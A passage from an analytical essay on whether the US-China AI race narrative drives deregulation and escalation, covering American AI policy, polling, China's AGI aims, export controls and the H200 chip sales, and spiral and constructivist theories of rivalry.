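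On the second condition, Abiri relies largely on experience with environmental rules. One review of research on these rules found that they usually had little effect on competitiveness and could lead companies to develop cleaner technology. AI may be different, because a delay of three months matters more in a field that changes every few months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts the racers' premise that it would matter enormously who built superintelligence first, but still concludes that the effect of safety rules on the race is so small that it could go in either direction. The large American advantage in computing supports this conclusion, at least for rules that cost little compared with a new data centre.

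Abiri's first two claims are in slight tension. If America is only a few months ahead, a rule that delays it by a few months could erase the whole lead. He can answer that such a short lead is not worth having, but that answer depends on his third claim, that deregulation makes a country less secure.

Abiri expects deregulation to cause harm first through cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, then through models that help people make biological weapons, and eventually through AGI that nobody can control. Some of these dangers would come from a country's own models whatever its rivals did. An American safety rule, for example, would protect Americans from an American system that escaped control, but it would do less against terrorists who could download an equally capable Chinese model. So Abiri has a strong case that deregulation is dangerous, but a country that regulates alone may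 get only part of the protection it wants.

### From California to the Oval Office

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had called Chinese "global dominance" the greatest single risk of AI. Among AI developers, OpenAI opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and Anthropic wrote after it was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

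Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, but the veto is weak evidence that fear of China decides such questions, because he gave other reasons. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not companies used them for anything risky, when smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also noted that most of the world's leading AI companies were in California, so he had local jobs and taxes to think about.

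President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. According to Arbel and Tokson, the order had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies. The White House called the order's demands "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform six months earlier, citing lost innovation and "Radical Leftwing ideas" but not China. Trump would probably have revoked a Democratic president's order even without the race narrative.

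The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much more closely connected to the race. The administration called it "Winning the Race" and proposed to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, and delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. Those deletions have no obvious connection with China. Yet the plan also supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of frontier models for dangers to national security. Officials who thought they were in a race therefore kept some precautions, mainly those they could also defend as protecting the country.

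Vice President JD Vance went further, worrying that if America paused for safety, it might find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was most open about trading safety for speed when he ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI. Arbel and Tokson report that he thought moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want.

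In May 2026 the race argument apparently stopped an order that the government had written. The draft would have set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new frontier models before release, so that officials and trusted companies could find and fix security weaknesses. It ruled out mandatory licences. The White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand.

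Trump said he postponed signing an executive order on AI because "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Associated Press, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). His former adviser David Sacks had telephoned him that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and hand China the lead (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Fortune (2026) also attributes the decision to lobbying by technology billionaires. Another source gave Frazier and Rozenshtein a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

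The order would have allowed for 90 days of review before release, and Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support it, accept that a participating laboratory would launch its products later than one that stayed out. But a developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one. The delay would therefore matter a good deal in the commercial race for customers but much less in a race to superintelligence, a distinction Trump did not make.

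Some of Trump's supporters also wanted stricter rules. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from the president's political movement had asked for mandatory testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign the order, although he too sees AI as a race and has written that the real threat to AI safety is letting another country set the global standard. The argument about China led to the ceremony's cancellation but delayed the policy by only twelve days, as the White House released a version of the order on 2 June.

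### Laws that passed anyway

A year after his veto, Newsom signed another frontier AI law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed one too. Legislators in these states had heard the argument about China many times. Industry groups also used it in 2025 to ask Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The House passed the ban as part of a larger bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

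These are defeats for the race narrative. If most American politicians believed that any regulation could make the country lose its independence, they would not have voted this way. Some may have thought the new laws too mild to slow anyone down. SB 53 mostly requires companies to say what they will do and then do it, rather than telling them which tests their models must pass, as a stricter law might. The race argument may have helped weaken the law, but so did Newsom's other objections to SB 1047, and their effects are hard to separate.

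SB 53 also lets companies revise their frameworks if they publish the changes and give reasons. GovAI counts voluntary policies like Anthropic's among the foundations of the laws in California and New York and of the European Union's AI Act. A law based on a company's own promises can end up with the same conditions the company attached to them. If a framework allows weaker safeguards when a rival is careless, the developer could presumably weaken its own without breaking the law.

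China's experience counts against the view that a country must choose between regulating AI and competing in it. In July 2023 the Chinese government issued interim rules for companies that offer the public generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. The rules require security assessments, registration of algorithms and respect for "core socialist values". Chinese models still came much closer to American ones over the next two years.

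Abiri sees a version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing as well. An earlier draft of the rules would have required every such service to get a licence in advance and to guarantee that its output was true. The government dropped both requirements, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that its lenient approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Most of the remaining rules protect the Communist Party's control of information, and we can learn little from censorship about the cost of testing for biological weapons. Still, China has put considerable burdens on its AI companies for reasons of its own, and Americans who want to drop safety rules because they believe China has none are mistaken.

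These cases suggest that the argument has the most influence when a few people who already dislike regulation make the decision. It worked on Trump for twelve days. It was much less effective in the Senate and in state legislatures, where more people had a say and voters worried about what AI might do to them.

### Whether the argument changes people's minds

An experiment could test this more directly by giving a random half of the participants a message about the race with China and then asking everyone how strictly the government should regulate AI. No published experiment appears to have done this, so there is no good estimate of how much a race message reduces support for regulation.

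The closest evidence is a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. One group read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. A second read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third read a similar warning with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of everyone. A control group read no article. The researchers then asked all four groups about military investment in AI and cooperation with China.

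The message about staying ahead had little effect. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, but Hawking's did not, which is a reason to be cautious about both results. Before the experiment began, every participant, including those in the control group, read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment can therefore show whether another argument about the race changes opinions, but not how opinions change when people first hear that there is a race.

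*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a larger experiment on politicians. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information, about either technological competition or the ethics of AI. The stories included growing competition with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of faulty facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

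Compared with emails that only described the think tank, emails with stories increased engagement by 34%, and emails with expert information increased it by 28%. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending an online seminar, none of which requires changing a vote. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release. But the results count against the idea that politicians pay attention to AI only when somebody mentions China.

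A conservative polling group, America's New Majority Project, found that opinion changed after people considered the threat that China might become the world leader in AI. A minority of 33% then wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The group calls this "a 14% increase" on their first answers. The original figure was 19% if the group means percentage points, or about 29% if it means a relative increase. The pollsters apparently asked the same people twice and had no control group, so some may have changed their answer because they guessed the purpose of the second question.

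Ordinary polls have found similar results. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A survey by the same firm a year earlier found that most voters also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more careful method, asking people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of rules whose features varied at random. On average they favoured safety over innovation, but the published comparison did not involve a rival country.

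Americans have absorbed parts of the race narrative. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many people thought China was more advanced in AI as thought the United States was, although American companies had the best models. In the same survey, 43% said that American leadership was extremely or very important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who are more familiar with AI applications care more about American leadership. They may understand the stakes better, or they may just have heard more talk of a race.

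Many voters evidently believe that China is a serious competitor and still want stricter rules, so it is hard to blame public opinion for deregulation. But supporting regulation in a poll takes no effort, and few people choose a president for his policy on testing frontier models. The companies affected by such a policy care about it a great deal, and some of their allies can call the president on the morning he is due to sign it.

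## Whether China is racing, and whether American moves make it race

The Chinese government has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, and few people in this debate deny it. The disagreement is about whether China is hurrying to build AGI or superintelligence before the United States does. If it isn't, the most dramatic race narrative was false when Americans began to tell it, and it could become self-fulfilling only if American actions made China speed up.

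### The case that Beijing has other aims

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, accepts that the United States and China compete, but argues that the stronger versions of the race narrative don't match how people in China describe their own efforts. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

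Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, gave their evidence in The Wire China in September 2025. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and thought current methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough. The country's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of heavy investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. An April 2025 law also promised private companies stronger protection, whereas a crash programme would presumably have put them under closer state control.

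The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is a plan to get AI into use, with a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke connect the plan to Beijing's wish to stop depending on cheap exports for growth. A country could reach the target without building AGI, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) introduced the plan as Beijing's "latest strategy for winning the AI race". At Davos in January 2026, the Chinese academic Gong Ke said that the document doesn't mention AGI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, treats AGI as something to explore and sets no date for building it.

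Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industrial policy, makes a similar distinction in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. He argues that American firms are chasing AGI while Chinese firms compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. American Affairs calls Beijing's wish for leadership "beyond dispute" but says Beijing measures success differently. If widespread use matters more than having the best model, China could win the economic contest without entering the AGI race that worries Washington.

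ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* staged a debate in April 2025 between a believer and a sceptic on whether China is racing to AGI. It judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, because there was no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon and AI was one priority among many. The believer's best argument was that DeepSeek's success had changed how Beijing discussed AI and brought it more high-level attention. *Comprehensive up to date resources*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces the verdict.

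China's work on AI safety is also hard to reconcile with the idea that its government wants AGI at any price. The Communist Party's 2024 reform programme proposed an oversight system for AI safety. That August, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. None of this proves that Chinese laboratories are careful, since a government can publish principles and ignore them.

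These sources are less independent than their number suggests. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh and on ChinaTalk, and nearly everyone reads the same public documents. The same weakness affects the people who promote the race narrative in Washington. Public documents are good evidence of what Beijing wants its officials and companies to do, because it is hard to carry out a plan across a whole economy without publishing it. They are much weaker evidence that China has no secret programme.

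### The evidence on the other side

Chinese executives say openly that they want to build AGI. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, made it his company's primary objective in early 2025, and that September he said AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has also named AGI as his goal. In *Does China care about AGI?* (High Capacity newsletter, February 2026), Chan agrees that technology leaders and researchers in China talk freely about AGI, but he doesn't find policymakers equally focused on a race.

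So the race narrative is at least partly right about Chinese companies. Their ambitions would matter even if Beijing never adopted them, because a private laboratory can build a dangerous system too. But American companies say the same things to attract investors and staff, and Alibaba's desire to beat OpenAI is weak evidence about the Chinese state's aims.

Chinese models have also come close to the best American ones. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from 12 to 14, although such estimates depend heavily on the tests used. American officials often explain the progress by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. In testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chan called distillation campaigns serious but said they could improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories had made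 real innovations. Good models prove ability, but they don't show what the government means to do with it.

A better objection is that using AI widely may be China's route to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that exposing AI to real-world problems in Wuhan supports China's progress towards general AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese researchers who expect AI to reach human-level intelligence by learning through a body, such as a robot's. If they are right, factories full of robots are part of an AGI programme even if no plan mentions AGI, and the AI+ Initiative is compatible with a long-term attempt to build it. It would still be a strange way to pursue AGI quickly, since a government that expected the race to end in 2028 would be unlikely to rely on equipping factories by 2030.

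China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and its armed forces have worked on AI for drones, targeting and decision support ever since. The American military has good reason to worry about this work, but none of it requires AGI, so it isn't evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

There are also some signs of secrecy, which a real race should produce, according to *Against racing to AGI*. *The three main doctrines* mentions reports that Chinese AI leaders have been warned not to travel to the United States, in case they are detained or pressed for secrets. More recently, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) noted public reports that Beijing was considering restrictions on exporting its most advanced models, though the heads of Chinese laboratories said that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing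 their models' weights. If Beijing did stop them from publishing weights, one of the best arguments that it isn't racing would no longer hold.

The remaining possibility is a hidden state project, which nobody outside the Chinese government can rule out. The United States kept the original Manhattan Project secret from most of its own officials. But a project large enough to beat American laboratories would need enormous amounts of electricity, many of China's best researchers and most of its best chips. Even if China could hide the purpose of a data centre, the resulting shortage of chips elsewhere in the country would be hard to hide.

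Past estimates of Chinese AI progress also give reason for caution. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated it. The paper adds that simply extrapolating existing trends could have predicted the performance of DeepSeek's model, which many Americans treated as a shock. Others have underestimated China, expecting export controls to keep it years behind.

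As of late 2026, China's central government probably isn't racing to superintelligence, although several Chinese companies would like to reach it. This conclusion is more certain for the government's public policy than for anything it might be doing in secret.

### Jervis and the spiral

A country that isn't racing may start. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, gives the standard account of how this happens between states that would prefer not to fight. It argues that whether a state can make itself safer without making others less safe depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, doesn't threaten neighbours because it can't be used to invade them. The situation is most dangerous when attack is easier and nobody can tell the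 two kinds of preparation apart.

AI does badly on the second condition, because the same chips and data centres can train a model to design medicines or to break into a power grid. Whether AI favours attack is unknown, but anyone who believes it can give a country a decisive strategic advantage already assumes that it does, overwhelmingly. The race narrative therefore describes the conditions under which Jervis would expect the most trouble.

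In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis added a psychological point. Leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful and tend to assume that their rival knows it too. When the rival arms itself anyway, they conclude that it must be planning something, since it can't be afraid of them. The rival reasons the same way, a pattern Jervis called the spiral model.

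Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described American chip restrictions as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. He had said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In March 2023, Xi Jinping described a Western campaign of "containment, encirclement and suppression". If Sullivan did intend the restrictions to be narrow, the Chinese leadership either did not believe him or thought the restricted technologies included everything that mattered.

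Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and is encouraged by any concession, which it takes as weakness. Firmness stops such a rival but makes a spiral worse, whereas reassurance ends a spiral. People who think the AI race must be won usually have the deterrence model in mind. Describing spirals won't persuade them, because the disagreement is about what China wants.

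### How an exaggeration can grow

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, had already turned this kind of spiral into mathematics between the world wars. He assumed that a country arms faster when its rival is well armed and more slowly when its own arms are expensive. With an added term for exaggeration, b, which Richardson's own equation lacks, the change in one side's effort is

dx/dt = k(1 + b)y − ax + g.

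Here x is the side's own effort and y is its rival's. The other terms are k, how strongly the side reacts to its rival; a, the drag from cost and fatigue; and g, the push from its own reasons. If b is 0.2, the side overestimates its rival's effort by 20%. Each side has an equation like this, and their efforts stop changing when the total push on each side equals its drag.

If a is 1, k is 0.8 and g is 1 on both sides, and each side sees the other accurately, then x = 0.8y + 1 and y = 0.8x + 1, so each settles at 5. Without a rival, each would settle at 1, so four fifths of each side's effort is a reaction to the other.

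Now suppose one side overestimates the other by 20%. At first it thinks its rival is at 6, so it does more. The rival, which sees accurately, responds to this real increase, and the two keep responding to each other until the first side reaches about 8.4 and the rival about 7.8. The rival ends up well above the 6 that the first side wrongly feared, so anyone looking back would think the original estimate had been too low.

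| Situation | First side settles at | Rival settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Both see accurately | 5 | 5 |
| First side overestimates by 20% | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Both overestimate by 20% | 25 | 25 |
| First side overestimates by 20%, both react half as strongly (k = 0.4) | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| First side overestimates by 20%, rival doesn't react | 2 | 1 |

These invented numbers illustrate the argument and don't estimate the size of the real effect. The outcome depends heavily on k. If both sides react half as strongly, accurate beliefs would leave each at about 1.67. The first side would fear a rival at 2, but the rival would rise only to 1.7. If the rival doesn't react at all, it stays at 1 however much the other side exaggerates. With the original k, if both sides overestimate by 25%, they keep escalating without limit.

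The equation treats effort as a single quantity, which is a serious limitation for AI. China might react strongly to American moves on chips and hardly at all to American talk of superintelligence. The equation also leaves out the possibility of holding a rival back. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that several analysts concluded from DeepSeek that the United States should restrict China further, and did not think it had to speed up.

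### What China did after October 2022

Export controls are the best available evidence on whether China reacts to American moves, because they have known dates and China could not have missed them. They also have some connection to the race narrative, since the Biden administration reportedly designed them partly to secure a lead in AGI, according to The Wire China.

| Date | American move | What China did afterwards |
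|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment to make them | Complained to the World Trade Organization, restricted purchases from the American chipmaker Micron, and required licences to export the metals gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Extended the controls to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them | Announced export licences for graphite within days, and set up a third national chip fund in May 2024 |
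| December 2024 | Restricted advanced memory chips and about 140 more companies | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
| April–July 2025 | Blocked Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed it again | Discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed sales of the stronger H200 | Limited imports of it |
| November 2026 | Moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres | Promised countermeasures |

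China clearly retaliates. One ban came a day after an American rule, which is hard to explain as coincidence, although some of the slower responses may have had other causes, such as similar controls by Japan and the Netherlands. Restricting a metal penalizes the United States for its policy and gives Beijing something to trade away, but it doesn't bring anyone closer to AGI.

China has also tried to replace the chips it lost, but it is harder to tell how much of this is a reaction, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of about 204 billion in 2019, and a third of 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. If the third fund had exceeded the second by the same proportion as the second exceeded the first, it would have had about 300 billion yuan. On this crude calculation, at most about 44 billion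 yuan of the third fund was a response to the controls.

This calculation is a rough guide at best, because two funds are too few to show a trend. The second may have been partly a reaction to American moves, since the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. The calculation also ignores private behaviour, which probably changed more. Before 2022 Chinese technology companies bought Nvidia's chips because they were better, regardless of Beijing's views on self-reliance. The controls gave the same companies a strong reason to order from Huawei, whose products could improve only if somebody bought them. Nvidia's executives made this argument against the controls.

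State support for AI itself also grew. According to High Capacity's summary of a study of China's AI industrial policy, local governments have formed state-backed laboratories that do basic research and train specialists, and this kind of support will be critical to China's progress as American controls grow. But ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the first controls, and most governments became more interested in AI after its release. Chinese officials therefore had a reason to fund language models in 2023 even without an American threat.

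Some of the figures are also smaller than they look. *The three main doctrines* lists a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics as a sign of government interest in AGI. This seems to refer to a state venture fund that Beijing announced in March 2025. The government hopes to attract nearly that sum over 20 years, much of it from local governments and private investors. The fund also covers fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen, so the total would be about 50 billion yuan a year, or roughly $7 billion, across all its fields.

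There is no comparable evidence that the controls made China hurry towards AGI or drop precautions. Its rules on generative AI came into force in 2023, after the first controls, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that its commitments on AI governance had grown stronger since then. The controls seem to have made China try harder to do without American suppliers.

American export controls may also have slowed Chinese AI. The Asia Society's report from the 2026 World AI Conference found that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power but had found ways to work around the shortage. Graylin points out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls were tightening. It might have narrowed faster without them. The controls could have made China more determined to compete but less able to, and one effect may be larger than the other.

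### The chips that waited in Hong Kong

The December 2025 loosening of the controls is in some ways a better test than the controls were. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) gives the terms. President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A seller could ship no more than half as much to China as it shipped to American customers. Testers in the United States had to check the chips, which were also subject to a 25% tariff. The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, but far better than anything the United States had recently allowed.

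Chinese companies wanted the H200. Several large internet firms each obtained about 10,000, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the same family to China in the quarter that ended in October. Beijing was much less keen and restricted imports to help Chinese chipmakers. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. A CSET researcher said that China had largely refused to accept deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

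The chips warehoused in Hong Kong had roughly 20 times the computing power projected for all of Wuhan's computing centres in 2025, if the projection refers to the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, as Chinese figures usually do. CSET reports the projection as 30 exaflops, or 30 billion billion calculations a second, which on that assumption equals about 30,000 H200s.

If China's government believed that the country with the most computing power would soon dominate the world, it would surely have let the chips in. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a secret crash programme, and that China would hold back the chips with a probability of 20% if it had one and 60% if it didn't. Learning about Hong Kong should lower the chance they give to a secret programme to about 8%.

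Someone who still believes in the race could answer that Beijing is thinking further ahead. If it expects the contest to last 15 years, depending on an unreliable supplier is more dangerous than a year of slower progress. It may also have feared hidden tracking devices, or thought that its companies already had enough chips. American officials have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained on Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. According to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express, a recent study found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that support the claim. These answers are reasonable, but the first describes a long industrial rivalry rather than a sprint.

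The episode fits neither of Jervis's models well. An aggressor should have taken the chips, and a frightened rival should have relaxed when the threat eased. Beijing turned down most of the chips and kept building its own industry. Self-reliance may always have been the goal, in which case American policy made little difference. Or the controls may have convinced Beijing that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, and one friendly decision was not enough to change that. Beijing let its companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely before 2022, which gives the second explanation some support, but China had no good substitute to protect in those years.

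The sale was also a poor test of reassurance, because Trump did not present it as a step to calm a rivalry and Nvidia had lobbied for it for months. Then, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from accessing advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that the rule came just as Trump was preparing to meet Xi. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", and the Commerce Ministry in Beijing promised unspecified countermeasures. The following day Nvidia said it was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China, and gave no reason.

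Less than a year after Washington approved the sales, Chinese officials who had argued against relying on American chips could say that events had proved them right. This is a small self-confirming loop on the Chinese side, though they had good reason from the start to believe that American supply was unreliable.

### How a race could still begin

Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing to superintelligence yet. They also doubt that the United States is racing consistently, and give the H200 sales as an example. The November rule has since weakened that example, but the original decision still shows that a government can say it is in a race and still sell chips to its rival.

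They worry that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. The United States might then lose the race it had started. The contest could also lead to war, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Hurried developers might also lose control of superintelligence, which would be a disaster for whichever country was ahead.

An exaggerated view of a rival's AI capability would be especially hard to correct, because inspectors can't count capability the way they count missiles, and existing tests are imprecise. Two governments can look at the same models and reach different conclusions about who is ahead. In Richardson's terms, b could stay large for years.

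The argument's weak point is the claim that American talk makes China race. Rendall and colleagues support it with an essay in Palladium, and they have no evidence about how Chinese leaders make such decisions. Their own account also suggests why talk alone might fail. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. If Chinese leaders dismiss it too, they may be content to let the Americans waste money on it.

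If American laboratories visibly used AI to speed up their own research, Beijing could decide that the Americans had been right about the stakes. It would then be reacting to what the technology could do, and it might have reacted the same way if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. The race narrative would still matter, because it would have helped American laboratories reach that point sooner and given Beijing an idea of what the winner might do to the loser. A Chinese leader who has read for years that the United States seeks "global dominance" in AI has little reason to assume that an American superintelligence would leave China alone.

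Ó hÉigeartaigh sees a danger in the period before that. Some people in each country will believe that superintelligence is near, while others will think it is a fantasy and want to lead in AI for ordinary reasons. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed wildly about how destructive the weapons were. An American official could mistake a Chinese data centre built only to sell cloud services for a bid for world domination.

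### Where the evidence stops

The export controls come closest to showing a race narrative sustaining the race it describes. Americans who believed in the race helped to bring about the controls, and China responded by retaliating and trying harder to make its own chips. But the Biden administration also wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, and would probably have imposed some controls without any theory about AGI. The controls also explain only part of China's effort to make chips, since its chip programme was already eight years old when they were imposed.

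There is also some evidence that observers then count China's response as proof of the race. One American think tank's introduction described a plan to spread AI through the economy as a strategy for winning the race. A 20-year fund that covers hydrogen was taken as a sign of official interest in AGI. Both examples come from people who follow the subject closely, and neither establishes how often officials make the same mistake.

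The claim that American moves are making China race to superintelligence is still conjecture. No public evidence shows that Beijing has set up a crash programme, or that it has loosened a safety rule because of something an American laboratory did. Such a reaction may have begun in secret, or may begin once the technology looks more dangerous. But four years of export controls have mostly pushed China towards making its own chips, which it wanted to do anyway, and when Washington offered better ones, China left hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong.

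## Constructivist accounts of why rivalry beliefs persist

The chips waiting in Hong Kong suggested that Beijing was not rushing to build superintelligence, but anyone who already saw China as a determined rival could explain them as part of a longer plan. Constructivist scholars of international relations, who hold that interaction and shared ideas form states' interests and identities, try to explain why such beliefs last. They argue that states that have treated each other as rivals for long enough come to see rivalry as part of who they are and interpret new events accordingly.

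### Two strangers and a gesture

The best-known constructivist argument is about anarchy, which here means the absence of a world government to protect states from one another. Realists, who explain world politics by power and insecurity, think anarchy forces every state to look after itself and distrust the rest. In *Anarchy is What States Make of it*, Wendt (1992) agrees that states behave this way but denies that anarchy forces them to.

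Alexander Wendt imagines two actors, ego and alter, meeting for the first time. Both want to survive, and neither wants conquest. Ego makes a gesture, perhaps laying down its weapons or advancing. Alter can't see what ego intends, so it guesses from what the gesture looks like and from what alter itself would have meant by it. Alter then responds, and ego has to interpret the response.

After one exchange, two states each have a tentative idea of the other. Later exchanges confirm or contradict that idea, and after enough of them the states settle into roles. If each found the other's early moves threatening, they will have learned to distrust each other, and each will see itself as having to rely on its own strength.

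A realist would say that an actor meeting another for the first time should assume the worst, because a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that any stranger could be a murderer, and society would be impossible if people acted on such possibilities. People act on probabilities, which they learn from what others do. If aliens arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would fight. If they came in one ship and seemed to say they came in peace, we would be wary but would probably try to reassure them.

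Wendt admits that a single aggressive state can force the others to arm: "One predator will best a hundred pacifists." The damage spreads less if the predator appears after other states have learned to trust each other, because they can then combine against it. Reassurance won't change a state whose aggression comes entirely from domestic politics, but a state that became aggressive because others had attacked it might change if they treated it differently.

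*An Ontological Review of Wendt’s ‘Anarchy Is What States Make of It’*, an essay on the website E-International Relations, objects that Wendt's thought experiment presupposes the actors whose identities the meeting is supposed to create. The criticism is fair, but it matters little for AI, because the United States and China already had a history with each other. Washington's turn towards balancing against China dates to 2011, according to He and Heeks. In 2017 Trump's first administration named China a "strategic competitor", and Biden's later called it the most serious long-term challenge to the international order.

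China's 2017 AI plan looked to American officials like a competitor's move, while Canada's national AI strategy, announced a few months earlier, caused no comparable alarm. Wendt likewise argues that British missiles did not mean the same thing to Americans as Soviet missiles did. In figures cited by He and Heeks, the European Union's companies held about as many AI-related patents as China's, yet the usual race story includes only the United States and China. A realist can reasonably answer that Canada is small and the European Union has no army of its own.

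### Why a role is hard to drop

Although people made these roles, Wendt doesn't think they can easily unmake them. When states distrust one another, competing tends to help a government and generosity tends to hurt it. Governments also have reasons to keep a familiar role, because changing it creates uncertainty and breaks promises to voters and allies. He thought the United States, for example, would defend its identity as "leader of anticommunist crusades" more fiercely than its identity as a promoter of human rights.

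He calls realism itself a self-fulfilling prophecy, because governments that compete for power help create the insecurity that competition is supposed to solve. They then forget their part in it and treat the insecurity as a fact of nature. This is close to Biggs's condition that believers must misread the sequence of events.

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt distinguished three cultures of anarchy by whether states treat each other mainly as enemies, rivals or friends. Enemies deny each other's right to exist and observe no limits on violence. Rivals may fight over territory or advantage, but each accepts that the other will go on existing as a sovereign state. Friends settle their disputes without war and help each other if someone attacks. States may follow a culture's rules because others force them to, because it serves their interests, or because they think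 the rules are right, and a culture is hardest to change in the last case.

China's role depends on which AI race is being described. In a contest for customers and technical standards, China is a rival, and the loser sells less. In a race for a decisive strategic advantage, China is much closer to an enemy, because the loser would survive only if the winner allowed it. A politician who shifts from describing one race to describing the other therefore also changes the role assigned to China.

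### Attachment to a conflict

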